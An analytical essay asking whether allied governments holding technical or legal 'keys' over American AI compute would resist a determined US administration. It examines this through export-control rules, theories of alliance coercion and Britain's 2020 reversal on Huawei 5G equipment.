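# What allied compliance with US technology demands shows about allied independence

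## Allied keys over AI compute and the record of US demands

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would let allied governments block some uses of American AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. It is unclear whether those governments would do so against a determined US executive, meaning a president and administration willing to threaten allies to get their way, since no ally is known to have faced that choice. But allies have faced American demands about other technologies. Britain decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines. All three governments ended up doing roughly what Washington wanted. The lessons for a confrontation over AI depend on why they did so.

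### What an allied key is

An allied key is a technical or legal power that lets an allied government prevent some use of another country's AI compute from starting or continuing. People propose such keys because they worry about a single government or leader using the most capable AI alone. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sketches a coalition of democracies that would build advanced AI together. The coalition is meant to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because that would raise the risk of a world dictatorship. The plan gives the United States 52% of the votes and uses keys to guard against American defection, such as an administration that might seize full control of the project's data centres once the AI worked.

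Compute is a natural point of control over AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted that frontier training takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings, which are hard to hide. Owners can deny others access to physical chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A few firms also dominate the key steps of chip production. The researchers warned that this control may weaken, since developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability.

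With a permission key, no one can use the compute until the holder acts, so the holder can block its use by doing nothing. Sastry and colleagues described a speculative version in which chips would start a large job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. They compared it to permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Forethought proposed something similar for a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Each founding member would hold an encrypted part, and two thirds of them would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

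Unlike a permission key, a stop switch lets the compute run unless the holder acts to halt it. Forethought's plan includes kill switches in the data centres, within reach of the leaders of every founding member. Sastry and colleagues discussed chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and also an on-chip licence that the regulator would renew periodically. The second design is a permission key, because the chip stops or slows down unless the regulator renews the licence.

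To use a stop switch, a government under threat would have to act visibly against its most powerful ally, possibly within hours. With a permission key, it could refuse by stalling or asking for more information. But a permission key also makes its holder an obvious target, since Washington cannot proceed until the holder acts. In either case, the ally needs to know what the compute is doing, and Sastry and colleagues noted that some details of a training run would be too sensitive to share freely.

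### Three decisions

Forethought's list of founding members combines the Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) with countries essential to making chips. It includes Britain, the Netherlands and Japan, so their past dealings with Washington show how some of the governments that would hold the keys have behaved.

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. The United States tightened its sanctions on the company in May. On 14 July, according to the trade-law blog International Trade Compliance Update, ministers announced a ban on new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and the removal of all existing equipment by the end of 2027.

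The Dutch government issued a regulation in June 2023 that required licences for exports of some advanced chipmaking machines, a market in which the Dutch company ASML is central. The dispute with Washington is now about the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). In December the prime minister announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

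Japan imposed licence requirements on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, under its 1949 foreign trade law. The requirements cover exports to all regions, not just China.

### The machines at issue

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the most advanced, and only ASML makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the best DUV machines, called immersion machines, which send the light through a thin layer of water above the wafer.

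Immersion machines can partly replace EUV machines. According to the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, chipmakers first reached the 7-nanometre generation with immersion machines by exposing a handful of critical layers three or four times each. The extra exposures make production harder but still possible. A ban on EUV sales to China, which Washington pressed the Dutch to impose in 2019, therefore left China another way to make advanced chips, and the United States later turned its attention to immersion machines as well.

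### How Washington reaches foreign firms

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its basic instrument is the export licence. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items, and a seller may need its permission to export one, depending on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A second instrument, the Entity List, names particular companies, institutions and people. Anyone who wants to send them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, even for many goods that would otherwise move freely. Huawei is on the list. (A wider version, covering firms in which listed companies own half or more, is on hold until 10 January 2027 under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).)

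US jurisdiction extends beyond American goods, so both instruments can affect a Dutch firm selling a Dutch machine to China. The United States also makes heavy use of extraterritorial control, meaning rules that govern what firms in other countries may sell or service. Two such rules come up repeatedly in the allied cases.

Under the de minimis rule in *Part 734*, the current text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, the United States claims authority over a foreign-made item if controlled American content exceeds a set share of the item's value. The threshold is usually 25%, but it is 10% for a small group of embargoed countries. The exporter calculates the share by dividing the value of the controlled American content by the value of the whole item.

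A hypothetical Dutch machine sells for $50 million and contains $5 million of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 10% of the price, which is below the usual threshold, so the de minimis rule gives Washington no authority over a sale to China. If the bureau sets the threshold at zero, the same machine falls under US jurisdiction.

Something very similar happened with ASML's NXT:1980Di immersion machine. Dutch controls did not cover it, and Bits&Chips (2023) reported that ASML's products had escaped American jurisdiction because items with less than 25% US content were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) then cut that threshold to zero for certain lithography machines. The rule's immediate reach was fairly narrow. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, said the company would need a licence only where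 customers used the machines for advanced chipmaking (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said it expected the new rules to affect a limited number of Chinese factories.

The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. According to a footnote in Part 734, Japan listed such equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. An ally can therefore exempt its companies from this particular American rule by adopting its own control. It then makes the licensing decisions itself, but it has still done much of what the United States asked.

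Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on essential equipment derived from it. The rule can apply even if the finished product contains no American parts. Washington used it to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and other manufacturers from supplying Huawei with advanced chips, and Huawei's smartphone sales plummeted, according to Bits&Chips.

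The rule can also cover machines. If a company in Asia builds an advanced etching machine from local parts but adds a small control chip from a Taiwanese factory that runs on American tools, that chip can bring the entire machine under US jurisdiction when the buyer is in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule this far in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the wording covers effectively every chip on earth. Jurisdiction does not always amount to a veto, because the regulation excludes some transactions from the licence requirement. Washington can widen or narrow those exclusions as part of a bargain with an ally.

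CSIS found that allies can generally add items to their own control lists, but that none has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Because of this imbalance, the United States can bypass an ally and get the result it wants without the ally's consent.

Acting without allies has drawbacks, though, which help explain why American officials work so hard to persuade them. After the first broad chip controls of October 2022, one official told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join. Companies warned the bureau that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The bureau answered in its 2023 rule that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral forum for such controls. Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia, and CSIS estimated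 that adding an item could take up to three years.

Washington's extraterritorial reach also covers AI compute. The direct product rule for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An ally with a key to a data centre on its own soil might well hold it over chips that the United States already claims the power to license.

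### Compliance and independence

Compliance means that an ally did what the United States asked, whatever its reason. Independence is an ally's ability and willingness to refuse when it judges the demand wrong and refusing would harm its interests. Compliance is fairly easy to observe, but independence is harder, because a government that agrees with Washington never has to show whether it could have said no.

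An ally may comply because the United States threatened its trade, intelligence sharing or military protection. The clearest sign would be a government changing its decision after a threat without changing its own assessment of the issue. Such evidence would count heavily against relying on allied keys, because a determined US executive could make the same threats again.

The ally may instead have complied because it agreed with the United States. Its ministers and security services may have feared Chinese technology for their own reasons, and the American request may have affected only the timing. In that case, compliance reveals little about independence, because an allied key is meant for cases where the ally thinks Washington is wrong.

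The remaining possibility is that the United States had already changed the facts on which allies based their decisions. Britain officially explained its 2020 decision this way. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical adviser, judged that American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products, which would make overseeing them "significantly more challenging, and potentially impossible" (quoted in International Trade Compliance Update). On that account, British officials applied the same standard as before to products that would be harder to oversee. This is plausible, but a government that had given way to pressure would also have had reason to say it, so the official explanation alone doesn't show whether Britain gave way.

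These explanations can all be partly true of one decision. A minister may share some of Washington's fears, dislike the remedy, and sign anyway because a US rule would otherwise cover the same exports. An account of the British, Dutch and Japanese cases should therefore consider all three explanations, and especially what each government wanted before the US made its demand.

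## Theories of why allies give in to a stronger partner

An ally that receives an American demand has to compare two outcomes. If it complies, it bears the cost of doing so and collects anything Washington has offered in return. If it refuses, Washington may punish it, and may also find some way to get the result regardless. As a simple rule, the ally yields when

c(1 − b) < p·h + v

- c is the cost of complying, such as lost exports, Chinese retaliation, or giving up a policy the government believes in.
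- b is the chance that the United States imposes the result anyway if the ally refuses, which is bypass.
- p is the chance that the United States carries out its threat if the ally refuses.
- h is the harm the ally would suffer from the threatened punishment.
- v is the value of any inducement for complying.

The rule follows from comparing the ally's losses from complying and refusing. The ally loses c − v if it complies. If it refuses, it loses p·h on average, plus b·c because it still loses c if the United States bypasses it. The ally yields when c − v is smaller than p·h + b·c, which rearranges into the rule above.

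Suppose an ally would lose 10 by complying and the threatened harm is 40, with a one in five chance that Washington would carry out the threat. Washington offers nothing in return and cannot get the result alone. The expected loss from the threat is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the ally refuses. Now suppose that b, the chance that the United States imposes the result anyway, is 0.5. Refusing would then save the ally only 5 on average, which is less than 8, so it yields even though the threat has not grown. In this example, the ally yields once b passes 0.2.

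No one can measure these quantities precisely for a real government, but the rule is still useful for comparing the main theories of alliance politics, which differ mainly over which term matters most. The rule also covers an ally that already agrees with Washington. In that case, c is zero or negative and no threat is necessary.

### Why threats work better on friends

Drezner (1999) argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* that states concede more to allies than to enemies, even though it might seem safer to refuse an ally. He was writing about economic coercion, in which one or more states disrupt trade or finance with another, or threaten to, unless it meets a political demand.

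He began with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, and it still refused to give up any of Kuwait. Israel faced much milder pressure when the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees over new housing in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not freeze construction and lost the June 1992 election. Officials in both countries blamed his defeat on that refusal. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms.

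Drezner attributed the difference to what each government expected of future disputes. A state that gives way to an enemy hands it an advantage for the next dispute and gets a reputation for giving way. Allies have fewer future disputes to worry about, so an ally mostly weighs its immediate losses. But the stronger state is more reluctant to threaten an ally than an enemy. Drezner expected it to do so only when the disruption would hurt the ally far more than it would hurt the stronger state.

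This theory predicts that allies will rarely threaten each other openly over technology, but will make significant concessions when threatened. It also predicts that Washington will press hardest where an ally depends on American parts and the United States could easily do without the ally's goods. Washington would hold back where a rupture would hurt American companies almost as badly as the ally.

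The rule should also include r, the loss to an ally's reputation from being seen to give way. The ally then yields when c(1 − b) + r < p·h + v. The loss r is not multiplied by (1 − b) because an ally that refuses has not conceded anything, even if Washington overrides it. In the example with b at 0.5, the ally yields if r is zero but refuses if r is more than 3. A government may therefore have reason to refuse even when Washington will probably override it.

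Drezner in effect argues that r is usually small between allies. That assumption seems less safe with a determined US executive. An administration that made one demand after another would give allies good reason to expect more, and its threats might then work as poorly as threats against adversaries do.

### Dependence on trade and protection

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade creates political leverage. The economist Barry Eichengreen credits him with founding the field now called geoeconomics. Hirschman described an "influence effect", in which a dominant state gains political leverage because an interruption of trade would hurt its partners more than itself. He had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe, but he thought such power could also arise unplanned from ordinary trade between large and small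 countries. On this view, h is large for any ally that relies heavily on American customers or suppliers, and Washington can use that dependence to win compliance with its technology demands.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow from unequal dependence alone. Suppose trade between the United States and an ally produces gains of 100. The United States needs the trade less and has already used that advantage to secure 70 of the 100. To get a political concession as well, it has to accept a smaller share, perhaps 65. Both sides gain from this exchange only if the concession is worth more than 5 to Washington and the ally would accept less than 5 for it.

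In the rule, this makes trade part of the inducement, v, instead of the threat. It also suggests that tariffs and technology demands compete for the same leverage. Wagner noted that a large state that sets its tariffs to gain the most from trade cannot also use that trade for political influence. An administration that had already extracted every available trade concession would have to give some back to get an ally to adopt an export control.

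Wagner's model assumes that both governments know each other's interests. Real governments often do not, so a threat to trade could still work in practice. But Hirschman himself looked back critically at his book in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), and Wagner reports that he gave other reasons for thinking the influence effect was weaker than he had implied.

Most American allies also depend on the United States for defence. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes two fears that such states have. They fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to support them when they need it, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they would rather avoid. A state can reduce the risk of abandonment by supporting its partner more firmly, but this increases the risk of entrapment.

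Both fears apply to controls on technology for China. An ally that worries about losing American protection will judge h to be large, even if no official has linked the export control to defence, while one that worries about being drawn into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing will judge c to be large. Snyder's theory therefore predicts that an ally will comply only if it fears abandonment more than being drawn into that rivalry.

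Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in a world with two superpowers than in one with several great powers, and that this helped explain why NATO's members kept quarrelling in the 1980s. Presumably they could quarrel safely because the United States was unlikely to leave western Europe to the Soviet Union. Most of his historical evidence came from before the First World War. *Alliance politics* examined 22 episodes of bargaining between European allies in that period, which gives limited support for applying the theory to semiconductor exports.

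A threat of abandonment is more believable when the stronger state's resources are strained and voters or politicians want it to do less abroad, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*. It also has more effect on allies that face greater danger from their neighbours. But allies that can defend themselves are harder to control, so a president who frightens them into rearming may gain compliance now and have less leverage later.

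Protection can easily be counted twice in the rule. Protection the ally already has belongs in h, because Washington could withdraw it, and only new protection belongs in v. New promises may do little to win compliance. *Rethinking Alliance Politics in Asia*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, noted that American assurances do not guarantee a harder allied line on China. Allies sit closer to a possible front line and would bear a disproportionate share of the human and material losses.

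An ally might also comply without any threat or new promise, because compliance is part of the bargain it made when it joined the alliance. The political scientist James Morrow proposed in 1991 that the weaker state in an unequal alliance gains security and the stronger state gains autonomy, meaning freedom to pursue the changes it wants. In return for security, the weaker state gives the stronger one military bases or some control over its foreign and domestic policies. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. If he was right, adopting an export control is another concession of this kind. Allies should go along with technology demands fairly routinely as long as they value the protection more than what they give up, and outsiders looking for a specific threat may not find one.

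In *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Miyaoka compared this theory with Japan's experience. Japan's military spending has risen in most decades since the 1960s, and its forces have taken on a wider role in the alliance. Even so, the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards the American presence mostly grew, although one might expect Japan to have regained some freedom by contributing more. Miyaoka suggested that the bases also protect Japan, by making it almost certain that the United States would join a war there.

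Something similar could be true of export controls. If keeping chipmaking machines from China also makes Japan safer, the real c is lower than it appears from the lost sales. Bases differ from machine exports, and Japan is only one case. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a stronger ally will be more independent.

### When refusal would change little

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) offered an explanation of why the United States can so often act alone. They described the world economy as a set of networks in which links between banks, companies or computers carry money, goods and information. As these networks grow, a few hubs tend to end up handling most of the traffic, because a service is more valuable to each user when it has many users, so newcomers join the one that most others already use. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments,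 had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they called the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information from American internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies shut out other countries. Governments that share control of hubs may have to work together. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its allies could use it as a chokepoint only as long as they agreed.

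Washington has extraterritorial rules that reach many foreign chipmaking machines and an agency to enforce them, so control over chipmaking is less shared than ASML's being Dutch suggests. The theory therefore predicts that allies can hold out when a hub is beyond the reach of American law, but will struggle when it is located abroad and still subject to that law.

The evidence for this is indirect. Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet in detail, but mentioned supply chains only as an area where anecdotes suggested the same pattern. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, also defined the result cautiously, as a bargaining advantage over others in the network, which leaves room for a weaker state to get some of what it wants.

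Even a state with a formal veto can give in if a stronger partner is able to act without it. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states that could veto a joint decision. When the superpower could credibly act without them, these states accepted agreements they would otherwise have blocked. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, similarly argued that some governments joined European monetary union or the North American Free Trade Agreement even though it left them worse off than before, because the others would have gone ahead without them and they could no longer keep the status quo. Gruber called this ability to go ahead without others "go-it-alone power".

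The decision rule gives the same result. If b is 0.9, refusing saves the ally only 1 of its cost of 10. A threatened harm of 40 then makes it yield if the chance that Washington would carry out the threat is above 2.5%. For a government with a key to AI compute, b is the chance that the United States could run the compute without it. If that chance is high, even a threat that Washington is unlikely to carry out might be enough.

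Consent can bring an ally better terms, although the rule so far assumes that the result is equally bad for the ally whether it consents or not. Game Theory 101's *Insincere Voting on the Security Council* explains that states may decline to veto a military intervention they dislike if they expect it to happen anyway, because a resolution limits it. Similarly, an ally can adopt its own export control to keep the licensing decisions, as the Dutch may have done.

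If the ally would lose a larger amount, C, under the imposed result, it yields when c − b·C < p·h + v. Suppose c is 10, C is 16 and b is 0.7. The left side is then 10 − 11.2 = −1.2, so the ally complies even without a threat of punishment.

Washington still has reason to seek allied consent when it can act without it. Voeten found that agreements reached under the threat of unilateral action were usually not the superpower's first choice, because it had to offer terms that the others preferred to its acting alone. An ally may therefore get exemptions, a delay or a narrower control by threatening a confrontation, even one it would probably lose.

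### What the public record leaves out

Public disputes are an unrepresentative sample. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Drezner (2003) therefore argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end with a threat, before any sanctions are imposed. Counting only imposed sanctions will miss many of these successes. If a diplomat makes the threat in private, there may be no public record of either the threat or the ally's decision to give in.

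Washington also chooses what to ask for. If officials expect an ally to refuse and want to avoid a public quarrel, they may never make the demand. The ally's independence has then had an effect, but there is no refusal to record.

| What happens | Occasions | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington expects a refusal and never asks | 50 | No |
| Washington asks and the ally quietly complies | 30 | No |
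| A public dispute ends with the ally yielding | 12 | Yes |
| A public dispute ends with the ally refusing | 8 | Yes |

An observer would see 20 disputes and conclude that the ally yields 60% of the time. The ally actually yielded to 42 of the 50 demands it received, or 84%, so the visible record understates how often it gives in when asked. But Washington got its way on only 42 of the 100 occasions, and by that measure the visible record makes the ally look too compliant. Either error could be much larger with different numbers, and no one knows the real numbers.

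The missing cases are also not a random sample. If both governments knew every term in the rule, they would know who would give way and would have little reason to fight in public. Open disputes are most likely when the two sides of the rule are nearly equal, or when the governments disagree about p or b. The best-documented cases may therefore be unrepresentative.

Research on sanctions has had a similar problem for decades. Drezner complained in 1999 that scholars kept returning to famous cases such as Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq, where the opponents were usually adversaries and the demands were not negotiable, and concluded from them that sanctions hardly ever work. In a broader database of 116 cases by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, more than 35% were successes on the strictest definition. Such statistical comparisons rely less on famous cases, but they still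 cannot include demands that no one made.

### Domestic politics and joint refusal

The rule treats an ally as one person, but ministers have to worry about their own positions. Drezner's survey of the research describes several ways outside pressure can backfire. Citizens may rally behind a government that a foreign power is threatening, and companies that compete with imports may gain from a trade dispute. A weak leader who depends on a few hardliners may be unable to make concessions that a leader with broad support could make.

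These considerations add a term, d, to the left side of the rule for the political support a government would lose by giving in. Like reputation, it stands outside the bracket, because voters who would punish a minister for giving in may forgive one whom Washington overruled. It probably also depends on publicity. In the example with b at 0.5, if the demand is private and d is zero, the comparison is 5 against 8, and the ally yields. If the demand leaks and d rises to 4, the comparison becomes 9 against 8, and the ally refuses. This is another reason to suspect that quiet compliance is more common than public compliance.

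Domestic politics can also work in Washington's favour. Exporters who fear losing the American market may lobby their government to give in, and voters may share Washington's view of China, in which case d is negative. Shamir's defeat shows that a government can lose office by holding out. Drezner thought these opposing effects might roughly cancel out over many cases. But an allied key could depend on a single cabinet, and an average over many cases is little help in predicting what one cabinet will do.

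Allies can also refuse together. The United States would then have fewer alternative suppliers or partners, so b would fall. Punishing several allies would hurt it more than punishing one, so p would probably fall too, and the allies could reduce h by compensating each other. If b drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and p from 0.2 to 0.1, each ally compares 8 with 4 and refuses. Wagner warned that multilateral bargaining is hard to analyse, but thought that unequal dependence would, if anything, matter less among many parties than between two.

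Such a group is hard to keep together. Drezner noted that members of a sanctions coalition are tempted to let the others bear the costs while they go on trading. Allies that resist Washington would face much the same temptation, since each could hope for a good private deal while the rest held firm.

ASML competes with Japan's Nikon in the market for immersion lithography machines. If only the Netherlands restricts its exports, Nikon can take some of ASML's customers, which makes Dutch compliance more expensive. If Japan adopts the same controls, that part of the cost disappears. Washington can therefore lower the cost of compliance, c, for both governments by persuading them to act at the same time.

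## Britain's reversal on Huawei in 2020

Britain's decisions on Huawei are a fairly clean test of these theories. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government rejected the Trump administration's request to exclude the company from 5G networks, but in July it agreed to do so. Both leaders were still in office, so something that happened between the two decisions probably explains the change. The decisions are also unusually well documented, because the government's technical advisers published their reasoning and a parliamentary committee questioned ministers shortly before they decided.

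### The January compromise

The January policy came out of a government review of telecoms suppliers launched in October 2018. In her written statement *UK telecommunications*, Baroness Morgan (2020), the culture secretary, announced limits on "high risk vendors", meaning suppliers that posed greater security risks. Operators had to keep these vendors' equipment out of the network core, which processes and stores sensitive data, and away from sensitive places and safety-critical systems. In the rest of the network, mainly the masts and antennas that connect phones, the vendors could have a share of up to 35%. For 5G, BT understood this cap to apply to both an operator's base stations and its traffic, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020).

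The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) arrived at this policy while assuming, as it had since Huawei entered the British market in 2003, that the Chinese state could force the company to hide malicious functions in its products. Its main safeguard was an evaluation centre in Banbury, which Huawei owned and the NCSC directed. Staff there could examine Huawei's products down to the source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board found serious engineering faults and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

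The NCSC still opposed a total ban, because it would have left Britain with only two large suppliers of mobile equipment, Ericsson and Nokia. If one of them failed, much of the country's network could fail with it. The NCSC told the Defence Committee that it could not make the case for excluding Huawei completely on cyber security grounds alone. It called the 35% cap a judgement and not a scientific calculation. Emily Taylor, who runs the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, told the committee that the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share.

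American officials argued that 5G would move sensitive processing out of the core and towards the masts, so keeping Huawei out of the core would protect little. The NCSC replied that engineers could still identify the sensitive functions and separate them. It also noted that the few governments with complete bans had published no technical detail to support them, and suspected that their reasons were geopolitical. Two days after the announcement, Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, was publicly urging Britain to reconsider, and 42 American lawmakers wrote to two Commons committees asking for a reversal. The government did not change its January decision, and the Defence Committee thought it clear that ministers had meant it to be final.

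But the policy depended on Parliament and on Huawei's equipment, neither of which ministers fully controlled. *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, from the UK government, acknowledged that operators could ignore the NCSC's advice, which had no legal force, until Parliament legislated. Ministers would have to bring a bill to the Commons, where MPs could try to turn the cap into a ban. The policy also allowed Huawei's equipment only as long as the NCSC could manage the risks, and that depended partly on what the equipment contained.

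### What the American rule did to Huawei's chips

The United States had already sanctioned Huawei once, by putting it on the Entity List in May 2019, but this did not change the NCSC's mind. The NCSC said the damage was limited because many of the components Huawei used contained too little American content to fall under US control, and Huawei had stockpiled many of the others. The stockpile gave Huawei time to redesign its products, often with chips from HiSilicon, its own design subsidiary. The Banbury centre had begun examining the modified products by December 2019, and the NCSC judged the changes manageable.

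On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department amended the foreign direct product rule, and the new version applied to those replacement chips. Suppliers anywhere now needed an American licence to send Huawei a chip it had helped to design, if they made it on equipment derived from controlled American technology. A similar restriction covered items Huawei developed with controlled American technology or software, and the three leading makers of chip-design software all had ties to the United States. The amount of American technology no longer mattered, and the rule applied to designs Huawei had finished years earlier. The NCSC concluded that no supplier could lawfully provide a Huawei-designed chip without a licence, and it did not expect Washington to grant licences for key products.

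The NCSC considered four ways in which Huawei might respond or its position might change.

Huawei said it would not break the American rules, and the NCSC warned that if it did, the United States might retaliate with an order that stopped Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks.

Huawei could buy general-purpose chips from other companies. But engineers normally choose the chips at the start of a design, so Huawei would have to rework existing products around unfamiliar parts, and the National Cyber Security Centre had little confidence that it could do so safely. Washington could also easily block these purchases by changing its export rule again, and it did so in August 2020.

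Huawei could instead try to build chips without American technology. It would need new design software and factory equipment, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades to develop. Even if Huawei succeeded, the Banbury centre would have to evaluate the new tools as well as the products made with them. The centre was already short of staff, and skilled security engineers were hard to hire. More staff might not have solved the problem, since there were no mature versions of such tools to study.

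The remaining possibility was that Washington would relax the sanctions, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

The rule also threatened the inspections directly. The Banbury centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so sending the centre new products or designs for testing could break American law. The NCSC was trying to move the centre into a separate company, but considered the whole safeguard unworkable until that happened.

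This reasoning is detailed and mostly technical, but it includes a forecast of American policy. The NCSC thought it highly likely that Washington would keep adjusting the sanctions until they worked. In the decision rule, that is a high estimate of b, the chance that the United States would get its way whatever Britain did.

There is some reason to doubt that the NCSC simply found the answer ministers needed. Its January advice had already warned that the Entity Listing might affect the availability and reliability of Huawei's products. The agency had also examined the 2019 sanctions and left its advice unchanged, although a harsher finding would have pleased Washington. A trade-press review, *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), found a mixture of rigour and improvisation in the published analysis, and found no reason for the change of policy apart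 from the American rule.

### Where ministers went beyond the advice

On 14 July Oliver Dowden (2020), who had replaced Morgan as culture secretary, told the Commons that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. He attributed the change to the American sanctions and the NCSC's new assessment. The NCSC's analysis shows that his explanation was only partly true.

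The NCSC advised operators not to use 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned in response to the American rule. Its safeguards would still cover equipment already in the networks and any remaining stock of the older designs. Huawei had offered to set aside enough of that stock to meet two British operators' expected needs for five years. But ministers banned purchases of all new Huawei 5G equipment, including the older designs.

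The government also ordered operators to remove equipment that the NCSC was still prepared to manage. The agency had studied the more drastic option of removing Huawei from every fixed and mobile network, and concluded that this would be far riskier than leaving the equipment in place. Its published analysis did not recommend removal from 5G alone either. Dowden said that MPs had sought a commitment to remove Huawei altogether, and "that is why" the government had concluded that a timetable for removal was necessary.

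In other respects the government did less than Huawei's opponents wanted. Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Mike Turner, two American critics of the January policy, had welcomed reports of a 2023 deadline. BT said removing Huawei within three years would cause blackouts across the country. Its chief executive, Philip Jansen, said the company ideally wanted seven years but could probably manage in five, Telecoms Tech News reported. Ministers gave operators a little over seven years. Because Britain had only one other large supplier of fibre broadband equipment, they also let companies keep buying it from Huawei for a transitional period, even though the American rule affected that equipment too.

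### The other pressures on the government

The United States linked Huawei to intelligence sharing both before and after the January decision. A 2019 US law required intelligence agencies to consider how much Chinese technology was in their partners' networks. In February 2020 Robert Strayer, a senior State Department official, warned that admitting Huawei would threaten intelligence sharing with Britain. Taylor told the Defence Committee that she knew of no earlier case of one Five Eyes member "essentially threatening" another over what equipment to buy.

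There is little evidence that these threats worked. Morgan said in January that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, had confirmed that the choice of 5G equipment had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data. Such data travels over separate, encrypted networks. The defence and culture secretaries later told the committee that the level and detail of intelligence sharing had not changed during the dispute. The committee, which also had private briefings from government experts, criticised ministers because it thought the possible damage to alliances should have been enough to make them start removing Huawei before the sanctions.

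Ministers had reason to deny that they had given in to a threat, and a private warning might have left no evidence. But Washington had made its public threat before the government refused its demand in January, and had not carried it out by the summer. That should have made the threat less credible, unless something happened in private to make it credible again.

It is harder to tell whether hopes of a trade deal influenced the decision. Britain had left the European Union on 31 January and opened trade negotiations with the United States on 5 May, ten days before the new chip rule, so it had reason to avoid a quarrel. However, Dowden did not mention the negotiations in his statement, and the Defence Committee did not discuss them in its chapter on geopolitics. Britain did not get a trade agreement before Donald Trump left office in January 2021. On 9 June Pompeo offered a different inducement,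 saying the United States was ready to help Britain build nuclear power plants and develop trusted 5G equipment. He was responding to Chinese threats to withdraw from British nuclear projects, but the official documents give no sign that his offer affected the decision.

The rebellion in the governing party is much better documented. On 10 March 2020 Conservative backbenchers tried to amend a minor telecoms bill to exclude high-risk vendors by the end of 2022. The government won by 306 votes to 282. The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027* put the number of Conservative rebels at 38. Johnson had won a majority of 80 three months earlier, but he would have lost this vote if another 13 MPs had changed sides.

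The telecoms security bill would soon give the rebels another chance. The government needed it to enforce even the January limits, and in March Dowden had promised to introduce it before the summer recess. In July he postponed it to the autumn and said it would now include the removal deadline. By this point d, the decision rule's term for the political damage from giving in, was probably negative for Johnson, since complying would please many of his own MPs.

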